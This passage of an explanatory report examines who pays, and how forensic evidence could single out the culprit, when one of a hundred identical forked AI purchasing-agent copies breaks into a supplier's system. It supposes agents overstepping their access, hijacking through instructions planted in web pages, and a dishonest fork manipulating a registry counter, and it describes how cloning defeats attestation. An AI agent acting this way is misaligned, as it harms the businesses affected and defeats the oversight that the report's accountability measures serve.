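This rule settles how much each liable party owes, but not who is liable. The supplier still has to connect each company to the loss. That is fairly easy when several wrongs combine, such as when the developer sold an agent that outsiders could easily hijack and the contractor gave it access to every supplier's system. It is much harder when one company's copy broke in and the other two copies did nothing.

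The supplier might argue that the three companies acted in concert. Under the US rules set out in the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), people are liable for someone else's wrong if they joined in a common plan to commit it, or if they knew the other person's conduct was wrongful and gave substantial help or encouragement. The plan can be an unspoken understanding. If two drivers race each other on a public road and one hits a pedestrian, both are liable.

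Using the same product is not enough to make companies jointly liable. The claimants in *Sindell* said that drug companies had acted in concert because they made a drug to one formula and relied on each other's tests. The court replied that manufacturers commonly do this, and that treating it as concerted action would make almost any company liable for its whole industry. Three operators who each bought a licence for the same agent are in much the same position. They would be more likely to be liable if they had agreed to let their copies collect confidential prices and share the results. If the copies started doing this by themselves, the supplier would have to show that the companies knew and went along with it.

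### Two hunters and one pellet

The best-known rule for an unknown culprit is alternative liability, which comes from *Summers v. Tice* (1948). In November 1945, Charles Summers was hunting quail with two companions when both shot at a bird in his direction from about 75 yards away. One pellet lodged in his eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Both men had been careless towards Summers, so the Supreme Court of California required each to prove that he hadn't caused the injury. Neither could, so the court held both liable for all of it.

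The court relied partly on *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient was injured while unconscious on the operating table. He could call on everyone who had charge of him to explain the injury, although they did not all work for one employer. *Ybarra* goes further than *Cassidy*, where a single hospital was liable for everyone who might have been at fault.

The rule in *Summers* requires a victim to prove that each defendant wronged the victim and that one of them caused the harm. In *Sindell*, the court also stressed that Summers had sued everyone who could have shot him. The supplier can name all three operators, but it has no proof yet that the intruder was one of their hundred copies, because anyone can type the name of a model. It would need evidence such as a password that existed only in the saved state from which all hundred copies started.

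It would also have to show that all three companies were careless. If none of them had removed an unrestricted key from the saved state, that would be good evidence. But an operator that had limited its copies' access did nothing comparable to firing towards a man, as both defendants did in *Summers*, so the case gives a court no reason to make that operator pay.

German law has a similar rule in section 830 of the Civil Code. If several people took part and nobody can determine which of them caused the damage, each is responsible for it, and section 840 makes them jointly and severally liable. German courts require that each person acted wrongfully in a way that could have caused the harm, and that one of them did cause it. A careful operator would therefore escape liability under German law too. But German courts have also applied section 830 to keepers of animals, who can be liable without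 fault. If legislators made operators of agents liable without fault, section 830 could cover careful operators as well as careless ones.

### Market-share liability for identical products

Judith Sindell blamed her bladder tumour on her mother's use of DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and so many years had passed that neither she nor the manufacturers could establish whose pills her mother had taken. *Summers* did not apply because only five of the 200 companies were still before the court, and the one that made the pills might not be among them.

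The court also considered industry-wide liability, which comes from a case about children injured by blasting caps. Six manufacturers made up almost the entire US industry and had left some of their safety work to a trade association, so the judge in that case was willing to treat them as joint controllers of the risk. The California court refused to extend this theory to 200 drug companies under close government regulation. Three operators are a small group, and if they had jointly chosen the saved state and its safety limits, their situation would be closer to the blasting-cap case than to the drug case.

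Under the court's new rule for DES, a claimant who cannot identify the manufacturer, through no fault of her own, may sue companies that together sold a "substantial share" of the identical product. Each company then pays damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills that caused the harm. One manufacturer had already left the case by showing that it did not sell DES until after Sindell was born.

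The Supreme Court of California later held in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985) that a company with 10 per cent of the national market did not have a substantial share. On that reasoning, the Australian supplier could not sue only the contractor with its ten copies. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the same court ruled that each manufacturer owes no more than its own share, even if others cannot pay.

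The market-share rule only partly fits copies made from one saved state. Every DES pill carried the same danger, whoever sold it, but the danger from a copy depends on its task, keys and supervision, which the operator chooses. If the danger lies in the model itself, the copies are like the pills, but they all come from one developer, so the supplier can be identified without market shares. The rule would be more useful if twenty businesses sold their own agents built on one freely downloadable model and the victim knew only the model's name.

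Dividing the loss by market share is also fairer over many cases than in one. The majority in *Sindell* expected each company's payments to roughly match the harm its own pills had done, which is plausible when thousands of women have claims. After a single break-in by one operator's copy, the other two operators will have paid for harm they didn't cause. Justice Richardson, who dissented, objected that a company could have to pay although it was "much more likely than not" that it had played no part. His objection applies to the contractor, which has a tenth of the copies, and to the Brazilian partner.

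### The English asbestos rule

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, considered the cases of three men with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer almost always caused by asbestos. More than one business had wrongly exposed each man to asbestos. A single fibre may start the disease, so doctors could not tell which business had caused it. The court held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make each business liable.

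Lord Bingham limited the rule to cases in which every defendant breached a duty to protect the worker from asbestos, work was the only realistic source of the disease, and science could not show which exposure was responsible. Copies of one agent meet part of this test because they are one type of danger from several sources. In *Wilsher*, by contrast, a premature baby went blind, and too much oxygen was only one of five possible causes. The House of Lords overturned a judgment in his favour because proving carelessness about one possible cause does not prove that it caused the blindness. The supplier would face the same difficulty if the intruder could equally have been a human burglar or another developer's agent.

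The requirement about science is a more serious obstacle. Nobody could have recorded which fibre made Mr Fairchild ill, but an operator can easily record what its copies do. A court might therefore refuse to extend the rule to a problem that better records would solve, or it might follow the reasoning in *Haft* and treat operators that kept no records more harshly. English judges have been cautious about extending the rule. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords recalled that it had narrowly refused to accept liability for increased risk in all medical negligence cases. A business loss of 100,000 euros is also a weaker reason for an exception than a fatal disease.

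*Barker* also limited each employer to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so each employer again owes the full amount, but proportional shares still apply to some other diseases. In *Sienkiewicz*, the employer had to pay in full even though it had added only 18 per cent to the asbestos that Enid Costello breathed in from the general atmosphere. The contractor's ten copies add about 11 per cent to the risk from the other ninety. The contractor would owe 100,000 euros under the mesothelioma rule and 10,000 under *Barker*.

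### The 100,000 euros divided

The amounts below assume that a court accepts that one of the hundred copies broke in but cannot tell which.

| Rule and facts | Wholesaler | Brazilian partner | Contractor | Supplier's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by number of copies | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| The same, but the contractor is insolvent | 60,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Joint and several liability, contractor insolvent | 66,667 | 33,333 | 0 | 0 |
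| Shares by number of copies, only the contractor careless | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Shares by hours run | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| Shares by copies running at the time | 33,333 | 50,000 | 16,667 | 0 |

Joint and several liability helps a victim most clearly when one operator is insolvent. If each operator owes only its share, the supplier loses whatever the contractor cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can recover the full 100,000 euros from the wholesaler, and the two solvent companies cover the contractor's shortfall. In the table, they split it in proportion to their copies. Some legal systems might instead leave the whole shortfall with the company that the supplier happened to sue, and the wholesaler would then bear 70,000 euros in total.

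If only the contractor was careless, *Summers* does not apply, because the other two companies did nothing wrong. The supplier would get 10,000 euros under a rule that made a careless operator pay for its share of the risk, but nothing under the ordinary rule, because a 10 per cent chance is not proof. If the wholesaler had been the only careless company, a court might infer from its 60 per cent share of the copies that its copy probably caused the loss, and the wholesaler would owe the full amount. Several of the judges in *Sienkiewicz* were wary of deciding a case on statistics alone. Lord Salmon had made a similar complaint decades earlier, in a case about a brick worker's skin disease. He pointed out that an employer could escape liability after raising a risk from 52 to 90 per cent, yet have to pay after raising it from 48 to 60.

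The number of copies is also a crude measure of risk. In the row for hours, on the assumption that the contractor's copies run all day and the others run for eight hours, the contractor has a tenth of the copies but a quarter of the running time. Hours are a sensible measure if nobody knows when the harm occurred. Here the supplier's log records the time, so only copies that were running at that moment should count. In the last row, on the assumption that forty of the Frankfurt copies were idle, the Brazilian partner pays the most.

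None of these measures accounts for how dangerous each company's copies were. If the contractor's reckless instructions made its copies ten times as likely to break in as the others, its fair share would be about 52,600 euros, not 10,000. A court could adjust the shares this way if it had evidence of the difference, but the figure of ten would be largely a guess.

Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, considers a related case in which one company's agent passes a job to a second company's agent, which calls on a third. Without a record of each handoff, a court cannot divide the blame by what each contributed. She suggests that legislators choose between joint and several liability, shares according to fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The presumption would give the victim an obvious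 first defendant, but it works less well for the hundred copies because none of them was coordinating the others.

### A flaw in every copy

If the developer supplied the agent with a flaw, all hundred copies would have it, no matter which one broke in. Such flaws usually fall under product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care.

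The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, expressly makes software a product. Its recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, add that this includes software customers use over the internet and that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A business that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. An operator can become one too if it substantially modifies the agent outside the developer's control and then puts it into service. Retraining the model for a new purpose could well qualify, but an ordinary buying instruction almost certainly would not.

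A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and weak protection against attackers can be a defect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm, so a developer cannot excuse itself by saying that the agent surprised it. According to one recital, a court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. That rule is aimed at products like pacemakers, but a hundred copies of one saved state are about as uniform as a series can be. A victim could therefore test a surviving copy and rely on the result, even though the copy that did the damage no longer exists.

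The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile a document that did not exist before. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, which includes lacking a log that the law required.
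- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such defects.
- If a case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. A claimant does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

The defendant can try to rebut each presumption. If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, and no contract can take away the victim's rights. An outsider's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability, so if a flaw let an attacker hijack the copy, the developer still owes the victim the full amount.

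None of this would help the supplier in the invented case, because only human beings can claim under the directive. It also excludes purely financial loss and damage to property or data that a business uses for its work. If the copy had also wiped a private customer's family photographs, that customer could claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the US bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details and it lost their money. Because the directive does not cover such losses, the customers could not use it to recover the money from the agent's seller.

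### When the directive starts to apply

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. The deadline for member states to pass their own laws is still 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

If a customer licensed an agent in November, before the new rules apply, and the agent starts a new copy in January, after they do, the definitions do not clearly settle whether the copy is a new product. This may not matter if the developer updates the agent, because a substantial modification brings the modified product under the new rules from the day of the change.

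Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public sign of progress. Delay matters to victims because they generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law.

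Even if the laws are passed on time, they will differ between countries. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the day. Developers of AI agents will probably use this defence often. Germany keeps it for most products, according to Reed Smith, while Finland continues to exclude it.

### Strict liability, insurance and compensation funds

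The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have benefited businesses like the supplier. It would have helped companies as well as private individuals prove claims based on fault. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament debated this gap in the law again in October 2026. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act. But that act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and gives victims no general right to compensation.

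Part of the debate concerns harm that occurs before a product reaches the market. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for agents still in testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation, so there may have been no product on the market under the Product Liability Directive. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new act to cover testing and development.

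The most detailed European plan for strict liability dates from October 2020, when the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems pay for harm even if they had been careful. They would have paid up to 2 million euros for death or injury and up to 1 million for property damage and certain economic losses, and they would have had to carry insurance. If a system had several operators, they would have been jointly and severally liable. In the United States, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability for the most dangerous AI development, with compulsory insurance to ensure that developers can pay.

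Under strict liability, the supplier would not have to prove that anyone was careless, but it would still not know whose copy broke in. The Parliament's rule on several operators was meant for companies involved in the same system, such as a business that uses it and another that keeps updating it. It is debatable whether three separate businesses, each with its own batch of copies, operate the "same system".

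Insurance can spread the cost in advance. If an insurer expected one such break-in a year among the hundred copies, it could charge about 1,000 euros for each copy, plus its own costs. The wholesaler would pay 60,000 euros a year, the partner 30,000 and the contractor 10,000, the same amounts as under market shares. But each company would know its amount beforehand and could lower its premium by taking precautions that the insurer can check. Copying creates a problem for insurers, who rely on their customers not all having accidents on the same day. One flaw in a widely used model could make thousands of agents misbehave at once.

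An ordinary liability policy also pays only when its holder is liable, so it doesn't cover a loss when the culprit is unknown. EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by an uninsured or unidentified vehicle, and motorists generally finance it through their premiums. A fund for unidentified agents could work the same way, much like the registry Karnow proposed in 1996. The supplier would probably have to prove a serious attempt to find the operator and show that an AI agent caused the loss. Countries can restrict payments for property damage by unidentified vehicles to discourage false claims. A fund for agents could attract false claims too, because a business could blame an unknown agent for its own mistake.

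The new product liability directive allows such funds but does not require them. Member states may use compensation schemes, preferably ones without public money, when nobody is liable or the liable companies are insolvent.

### Careful operators who pay for careless ones

The wholesaler may have restricted its copies, tested them and had people monitor them, yet under some of these rules it would still lose 60,000 euros because a contractor in Singapore did none of this. It also could not have supervised the contractor. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an organisation loses control over the whole system once several organisations run agents in a shared environment.

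*Summers*, section 830 and *Fairchild* largely meet this objection because they apply only to defendants who were at fault. The objection is much stronger against strict liability combined with shared payment. Defenders of that combination can reply that the operators chose to use agents and the supplier did not. The operators can also write contracts that make the careless party reimburse the others, and refuse to share a saved state with a company they do not trust. This reply assumes that the operators know each other, as the three in the invented case do. Strangers who bought the same agent from a website could not protect themselves in these ways.

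Sharing the loss can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose the contractor could have prevented the break-in by spending 20,000 euros on better controls. That spending would have made financial sense if the contractor expected to pay the whole 100,000-euro loss, but not if it expected to pay only a tenth. A fund financed by equal charges would weaken the incentive even more, unless it could reclaim the money from a culprit identified later.

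Both problems shrink if an operator can clear itself with good records. Under *Summers*, a wholesaler that proved none of its sixty copies was responsible would owe nothing, and the two remaining companies, if careless, would each be liable for the full 100,000 euros. The contractor would then have much more to lose from a competitor's good records. Under market shares, the same proof would probably leave the supplier 60,000 euros short, because the other two would still owe only 30,000 and 10,000. A court that wants operators to keep records should therefore prefer the *Summers* rule when the group is small and all its members were careless. That choice is fair only if an honest operator's records can prove that its copies were not involved.

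## Whether cryptographic proof can tell two identical copies apart

Under several of the rules for sharing a loss, an operator owes nothing if it can prove that its copies were not involved. Cryptography lets strangers check such a claim without trusting the operator, but it can distinguish two forks only if each has a secret that the other lacks. Forks that still share the keys from their saved state can prove exactly the same things.

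### What a signature proves

A valid digital signature shows that somebody who had a particular private key signed exactly this message. To check that the signer is present and not resending an old message, the other party can ask for a signature on a challenge, a random number it has just chosen. Ramil and colleagues explain that an impostor then needs the agent's private key as well as its identifier.

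Arbel and colleagues would base an A-corp's responsibility on possession of its keys. That works only while one party controls the keys. If a key is part of the saved state that all hundred copies share, any of them could have made a valid signature with it.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) objects that a key does not guarantee who operates an agent or what code it is running. Attestation is the usual way to check the code.

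### Attestation step by step

An attestation is a statement signed by hardware about what software is running on it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe the general design in a document for the Internet Engineering Task Force. Suppose the Australian supplier admits only agents that run the developer's unmodified software. It could check a Frankfurt copy as follows:

1. When the server starts, code in its read-only memory calculates a hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the agent's software. These hashes are the measurements.
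2. The supplier sends a fresh challenge.
3. The hardware puts the challenge and the measurements into a report and signs it with a private key that stays inside the chip.
4. A verifier, which may be the supplier or a company it trusts, checks the signature and confirms that a known manufacturer vouches for the chip's key.
5. The verifier looks for the challenge in the report. An old report would contain an old challenge.
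6. The verifier compares the measurements with the known hashes of the genuine software.
7. The supplier decides whether to let the copy in.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) applies this procedure to agents in a system called Omega. The main report includes a hash of the graphics processor's own report. It also includes a hash of a public key the machine has just created, so the user can set up an encrypted connection and know that the attested machine is at the other end.

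A successful check shows that particular software is running on genuine hardware. It does not show which of two forks is answering, because the same software produces the same measurements. If the forks are on different machines, the chips' keys may distinguish them, although some attestation schemes deliberately hide which machine signed. The check also doesn't show whom the copy works for, because the contractor in Singapore could run the same unmodified software as the wholesaler and pass.

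Attestation also does not show that an act was lawful. Otsuka and colleagues point out that secure hardware will faithfully run a hijacked agent, because an attacker's planted instructions change the agent's behaviour but not the measured software. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system meant to fill this gap for agents on supercomputers. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. Such a system might have flagged a purchasing agent that entered a supplier's private files, but only if someone had written a limit forbidding it.

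### Model hashes and fingerprints

A hash of the model's weights can show which model an agent uses. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so it can help detect tampering. But every copy has the same hash, as with the hash of a shared founding document, so Ramil and colleagues class it as only a "partial identifier". In the invented case, the hash could help exclude agents built on other models, but it could not distinguish between the hundred copies.

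Adding more information about the software does not tell identical copies apart. *Binding Agent ID* treats the whole program as the agent's identity and links it to an operator who has passed a biometric check. This could distinguish the wholesaler's copies from the contractor's, since different people would have authorised them. But if one person authorised sixty copies of the same program, all sixty would still have the same identity and operator.

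An agent's behaviour might also identify it. Ramil and colleagues propose recording its response times, refusal rate and other habits over a period such as thirty days. In one of their examples, an agent that supposedly answers within 200 milliseconds takes 220, which might mean that somebody has secretly replaced its model. However, forks begin with the same habits, and later differences may come from their tasks or from a slow server. A copy that exists for ten minutes has hardly any record to compare. Otsuka and colleagues also describe a method that uses a model's internal calculations to verify which model produced an answer, but this can't tell two forks apart because they use the same model.

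### Two forks that both present 42

Suppose an agent numbers its signed requests and keeps the count in its saved state. The operator saves the agent when the count is 41 and starts two forks, A and B, from that save. Fork A sends a signed order for paper, numbered 42. A registry whose last recorded number is 41 accepts it. A minute later, fork B sends a signed request for access to the supplier's stock system, also numbered 42.

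The registry now has two different requests with the same number and valid signatures, so at least two copies must have the key. (If the requests were identical, one copy might have sent its request twice after a network fault.) But the requests don't show which fork is the original, only that fork A made contact first. A dishonest fork could even skip ahead and sign with 50. The registry would accept that number and then reject the honest fork's 43, making the honest fork look like the duplicate. If only one fork ever contacts the registry, the registry cannot detect the duplication.

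Websites already have a version of this test. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard for logging in with a security key, includes a "signature counter". According to ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023), the counter is optional, but most security keys have one, and once a website has seen a number above zero, every later number must be higher. According to the standard, as quoted by Firstyear (2021), a counter that fails to rise may mean that at least two copies of the private key are in use. Under the standard, each website decides how to respond. Firstyear warns against storing a number that has gone backwards, because the website would then accept further requests from the copy with the lower count.

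ImperialViolet nevertheless advises websites to ignore the counter. That advice may be sensible for a device whose purpose is to keep its key from being copied, but it applies less well to AI agents, which are routinely copied.

There may also be no original, because both forks came from the same saved state and neither has a better claim unless the operator gave one priority. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* lists ways to do this, including an authority lease, which is a temporary right to act as the one active copy, and a fencing epoch, a number that rises with each authorised move so that programs can refuse requests from a copy with an older number. The system it describes enforces these rules only among its own cooperating programs. Outside services such as Slack do not check the numbers, so a detached copy with working credentials could keep using those services. To stop it,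 the service would have to check the numbers, or somebody would have to cancel the credentials.

### Keys created after the fork

The most direct remedy is to give each fork a new key pair, created inside a security chip that signs messages but never releases the private key. Copying the agent's files would not copy that key. An attestation report could include the new public key, as Omega's does, to link it to a particular machine and its software.

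*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) also derives an agent's identifier from its public key, so two forks with different keys would have different identifiers. But the design leaves out key replacement and other key management. This is the important part for forks, because two forks that keep the old key also keep the old identifier.

Even if a key cannot leave the chip, any program that can use the chip to sign can use that key. If the wholesaler runs twenty copies on one server and lets them all use one key, the signature identifies the server, not the copy. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a design that limits what a copy can get the chip to sign. Only registered components have access, and each session has an expiry time, a quota and a record of the user's exact instruction, which the agent cannot alter afterwards. The operator must also keep session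 tokens out of the saved state, or a copy restored from that state might continue another copy's session.

Keys of this kind also make an agent harder to move. A copy that moves from Frankfurt to Singapore has to leave its key behind and get a new one, and somebody must record that both keys belonged to the same agent. Without that record, an ordinary move looks as if one agent disappeared and another arrived.

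### Credentials that expire and counters kept elsewhere

Operators who cannot give every copy a hardware key can instead give each one a short-lived credential. Large companies already do this for ordinary software. Otsuka and colleagues describe a program called SPIRE that checks details of a process, such as its user account, its software image and the cloud machine it runs on, before issuing its credential. Two forks may match on all of these details, so the issuer has to assign a new name at each launch rather than derive the name from them.

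The main weakness of short-lived credentials is that an agent can fork while its credential is still valid. If a credential lasts five minutes and the agent forks ten seconds after receiving it, both forks can use it for almost five minutes, which is long enough for an agent to break into a computer. Tying the credential to a private key does not help if both forks have the key. The issuer will discover the duplicate when both forks ask for a renewal, but it will have the same difficulty as the registry that received 42 twice.

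A counter outside the copy has a different advantage, because nobody can turn it back by loading an old saved state. The registry could, for instance, give the agent a new random number in every reply and require that number in the next request. After a fork, only the first copy to send a request would receive the next number, and the registry would refuse the other, even if the operator intended that one to continue. Like Zhu and Wang's spending ledger, the registry can control only the actions that go through it.

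*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes running the registry like the internet's domain name system. A central authority would set the rules, registry operators would prevent duplicate registrations across providers, and registrars would check hardware attestations and issue login tokens. Because the tokens use existing standards, shops would need no special software. The proposal, last updated on 26 October 2026, is an individual submission with no formal standing. A registrar can use a hardware check to identify the machine that is enrolling, but that machine might run sixty copies, so the registrar would still depend on the operator to register each one.

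### Duplicated secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps a running program's memory hidden from the machine's owner. Running an agent in an enclave does not guarantee that only one copy of it is running. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026), Briongos, Karame and colleagues examined 72 applications designed for Intel's SGX enclaves. They found that an attacker who controlled the machine could exploit duplicates of 14 of them. In a database, for example, the attacker could send one customer's changes to one duplicate and another customer's to a second, so that the customers saw different versions of the same data.

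These attacks work without breaking the encryption. The hardware prevents people from copying a running enclave's memory, but it lets the machine's owner start as many copies of the same program as there is room for. The copies all have the same measurements, and those on one machine can open the same encrypted files. Intel acknowledges that it has no mechanism to tell them apart. Counters do not always prevent the attacks, and three of the 14 vulnerable applications already used one. A counter stops an attacker from restoring an old state, but not from starting two enclaves from the latest state.

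*No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, presented a defence called CloneBuster. Each enclave repeatedly fills part of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and measures how long it takes to read its data back. A duplicate uses the same part of the cache and pushes the data out, so reading becomes slower. The paper reported an accuracy score of up to 0.999, where 1 would mean no missed duplicates and no false alarms. The defence slowed applications by at most 4 per cent and added about 800 lines of code. It can also allow a set number of duplicates before raising the alarm, which would suit an operator that runs several copies on purpose. But it detects duplicates only on the same machine, and it does not identify which copy is the original.

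Other defences restrict other programs or depend on outsiders. One of the 72 applications reserves every hardware counter on the machine when it starts, so no duplicate can start, but no other program can use a counter either. Eleven use a trusted third party, usually a shared ledger like those behind cryptocurrencies. Briongos and Soriente say such parties are hard to find in practice. They also note that one well-known system, in which enclaves on several machines check for duplicates, can itself be duplicated during set-up unless a trusted administrator or another outside party helps.

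None of the 72 applications is an AI agent of the kind in the invented case, and systems such as Omega protect a whole virtual machine instead of a single enclave. But an agent has the same basic problem, because measuring its software cannot tell two copies apart. Hardware helps more when the copies run on different machines, because data that an SGX enclave has encrypted for its own use on one machine cannot be opened on another. The contractor's server in Singapore, for example, could not read a file that an enclave had encrypted this way in Frankfurt. For compensation, separating the three companies matters more than separating the wholesaler's sixty copies. Hardware can help separate the companies if each one creates its own keys on its own machines.

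### When the model runs on another machine

A Frankfurt copy may use a model on a cloud company's server in Sweden. An attestation from the wholesaler's own server would then cover the program that sends requests to the model and acts on the answers. It would not show which model produced those answers.

The model can even change while the agent appears to stay the same. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* reports a live test in which an agent kept its identity, memory and task history when its operators switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude. An attestation of the agent's own machine would be poor evidence of which model made the decisions, unless the measured software allowed only one model.

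To cover both machines, the supplier would need a report from each. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a large network router, where each component produces its own evidence and a lead component collects it for the verifier. For an agent, the cloud company would have to provide evidence about its model servers and link that evidence to the agent's particular request. A report showing only that the company was running the right model that day would not prove that the model had answered this agent.

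Even two valid attestation reports might not distinguish the copies. One model server can answer requests from a Frankfurt copy and a Singapore copy within the same second, using the same weights, and its attestation would be identical for both. The account or key sent with each request would distinguish them, but if the copies shared those too, the server could not tell them apart.

### Whether a chip can prove which country it is in

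An ordinary attestation does not include a reliable location. A machine can report that it is in Germany, but that is only a setting somebody entered. Satellite navigation is a poor solution. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

The leading alternative measures how quickly a chip replies. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Delaying the reply can only make a chip seem further away than it is. A chip in Virginia, about 6,500 kilometres from Frankfurt, needs at least 43 milliseconds to reply to a landmark there, so it could not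 appear to be in Frankfurt.

The method is much less precise when countries are close together. A circle with a radius of 1,500 kilometres around Frankfurt includes the data centres in all six countries where AWS's European setting may process a request. Even a reply within one millisecond means the chip could be up to 150 kilometres away, which is far enough to be in France. More landmarks would narrow the area, while ordinary network delays would widen it. The method can often rule out another continent, but it may not show which side of a European border the chip was on.

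The result also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone with physical access to the chip extracts the key, a different machine near the landmark can respond in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising a chip by physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of by a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

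Most work on chip location is for US export controls, which are meant to keep advanced AI chips out of China. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that combining timed replies with physical inspections is the most robust and feasible method. According to the paper, this combination should produce leads for investigators at a feasible but "non-trivial" cost, though its shortcomings have received too little attention.

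The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks for exported AI chips. In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association called such requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a report by *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could carry out the checks. In mid-November, the bill was one of three on chip security that might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill.

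Nvidia has since introduced its own requirement for "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Nvidia said on about 1 December that neoclouds outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of its products for audits by the US Commerce Department. If the contractor in Singapore rents its servers from such a company, there may soon be reliable records of where the servers' chips are.

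Those records would cover chips, and one chip may serve many customers in an hour, so an audit that places a chip in Singapore does not show whose agent was using it. To locate the intruder, the supplier would need a location check and a software attestation from the same chip at about the time of the break-in, and evidence linking the intruder's request to that chip. If the agent called a model on another machine, the supplier would need the same evidence for that machine.

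### The supplier's evidence after the copy is gone

Suppose each of the hundred copies had its own hardware key, created after the fork, and the intruder signed a login request before breaking in. The supplier's log would contain a signature that only one of the hundred keys could have made. Even if the copy had since been deleted, its key might still be in the chip, and a court could order the contractor to have its server sign a new challenge. A signature from the same key would show that the contractor's machine had made the earlier one too. If the contractor had also erased the key, the court would have to rely on the registry's record of who had registered it.

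If the intruder signed nothing, attestation cannot show afterwards which copy it was. The deleted copy cannot answer a new challenge, and a report from before the break-in exists only if somebody asked for one and saved it. The other ninety-nine copies could all prove that they are running the developer's genuine software, but the intruder may have been running it too. So even if all sixty of the wholesaler's copies passed every check, that would not prove that none of them broke in. To prove that, the wholesaler needs a record of what each copy was doing at the time.

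## Whether logs and investigations can show which copy acted

A log is a record that a program keeps of its activity. With a complete log for each of its sixty copies, the wholesaler could show what each was doing at the minute of the break-in. The supplier could compare its own log with those of all three companies and look for a match. But operators keep their own logs, usually to help with repairs rather than lawsuits, and a copy may be able to tamper with the log of its own actions.

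### What a log entry needs to contain

To single out one copy, and to help a court judge what it did, a log entry needs about six pieces of information. The contractor's entry for the break-in might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Singapore copy 7 | Which of the ten copies acted |
| Parent copy | Saved state 12, started by the contractor | What the copy inherited and who started it |
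| Time | 14:02:07 UTC | Whether the entry matches the supplier's log |
| Input | Text of a page on the supplier's website | What the copy had just read |
| Action | Login to the supplier's stock system | What the copy did |
| Authority | Credential to buy paper for up to 1,000 euros | Whether the copy had permission |

Operators have reasons to leave an agent's input out of the logs, since it takes up space and may contain personal data. But without the input, nobody can tell whether a copy was hijacked or went wrong by itself. An attacker's instructions usually reach an agent as ordinary text on a web page or in an email, and the logged action looks the same whether or not the copy read them.

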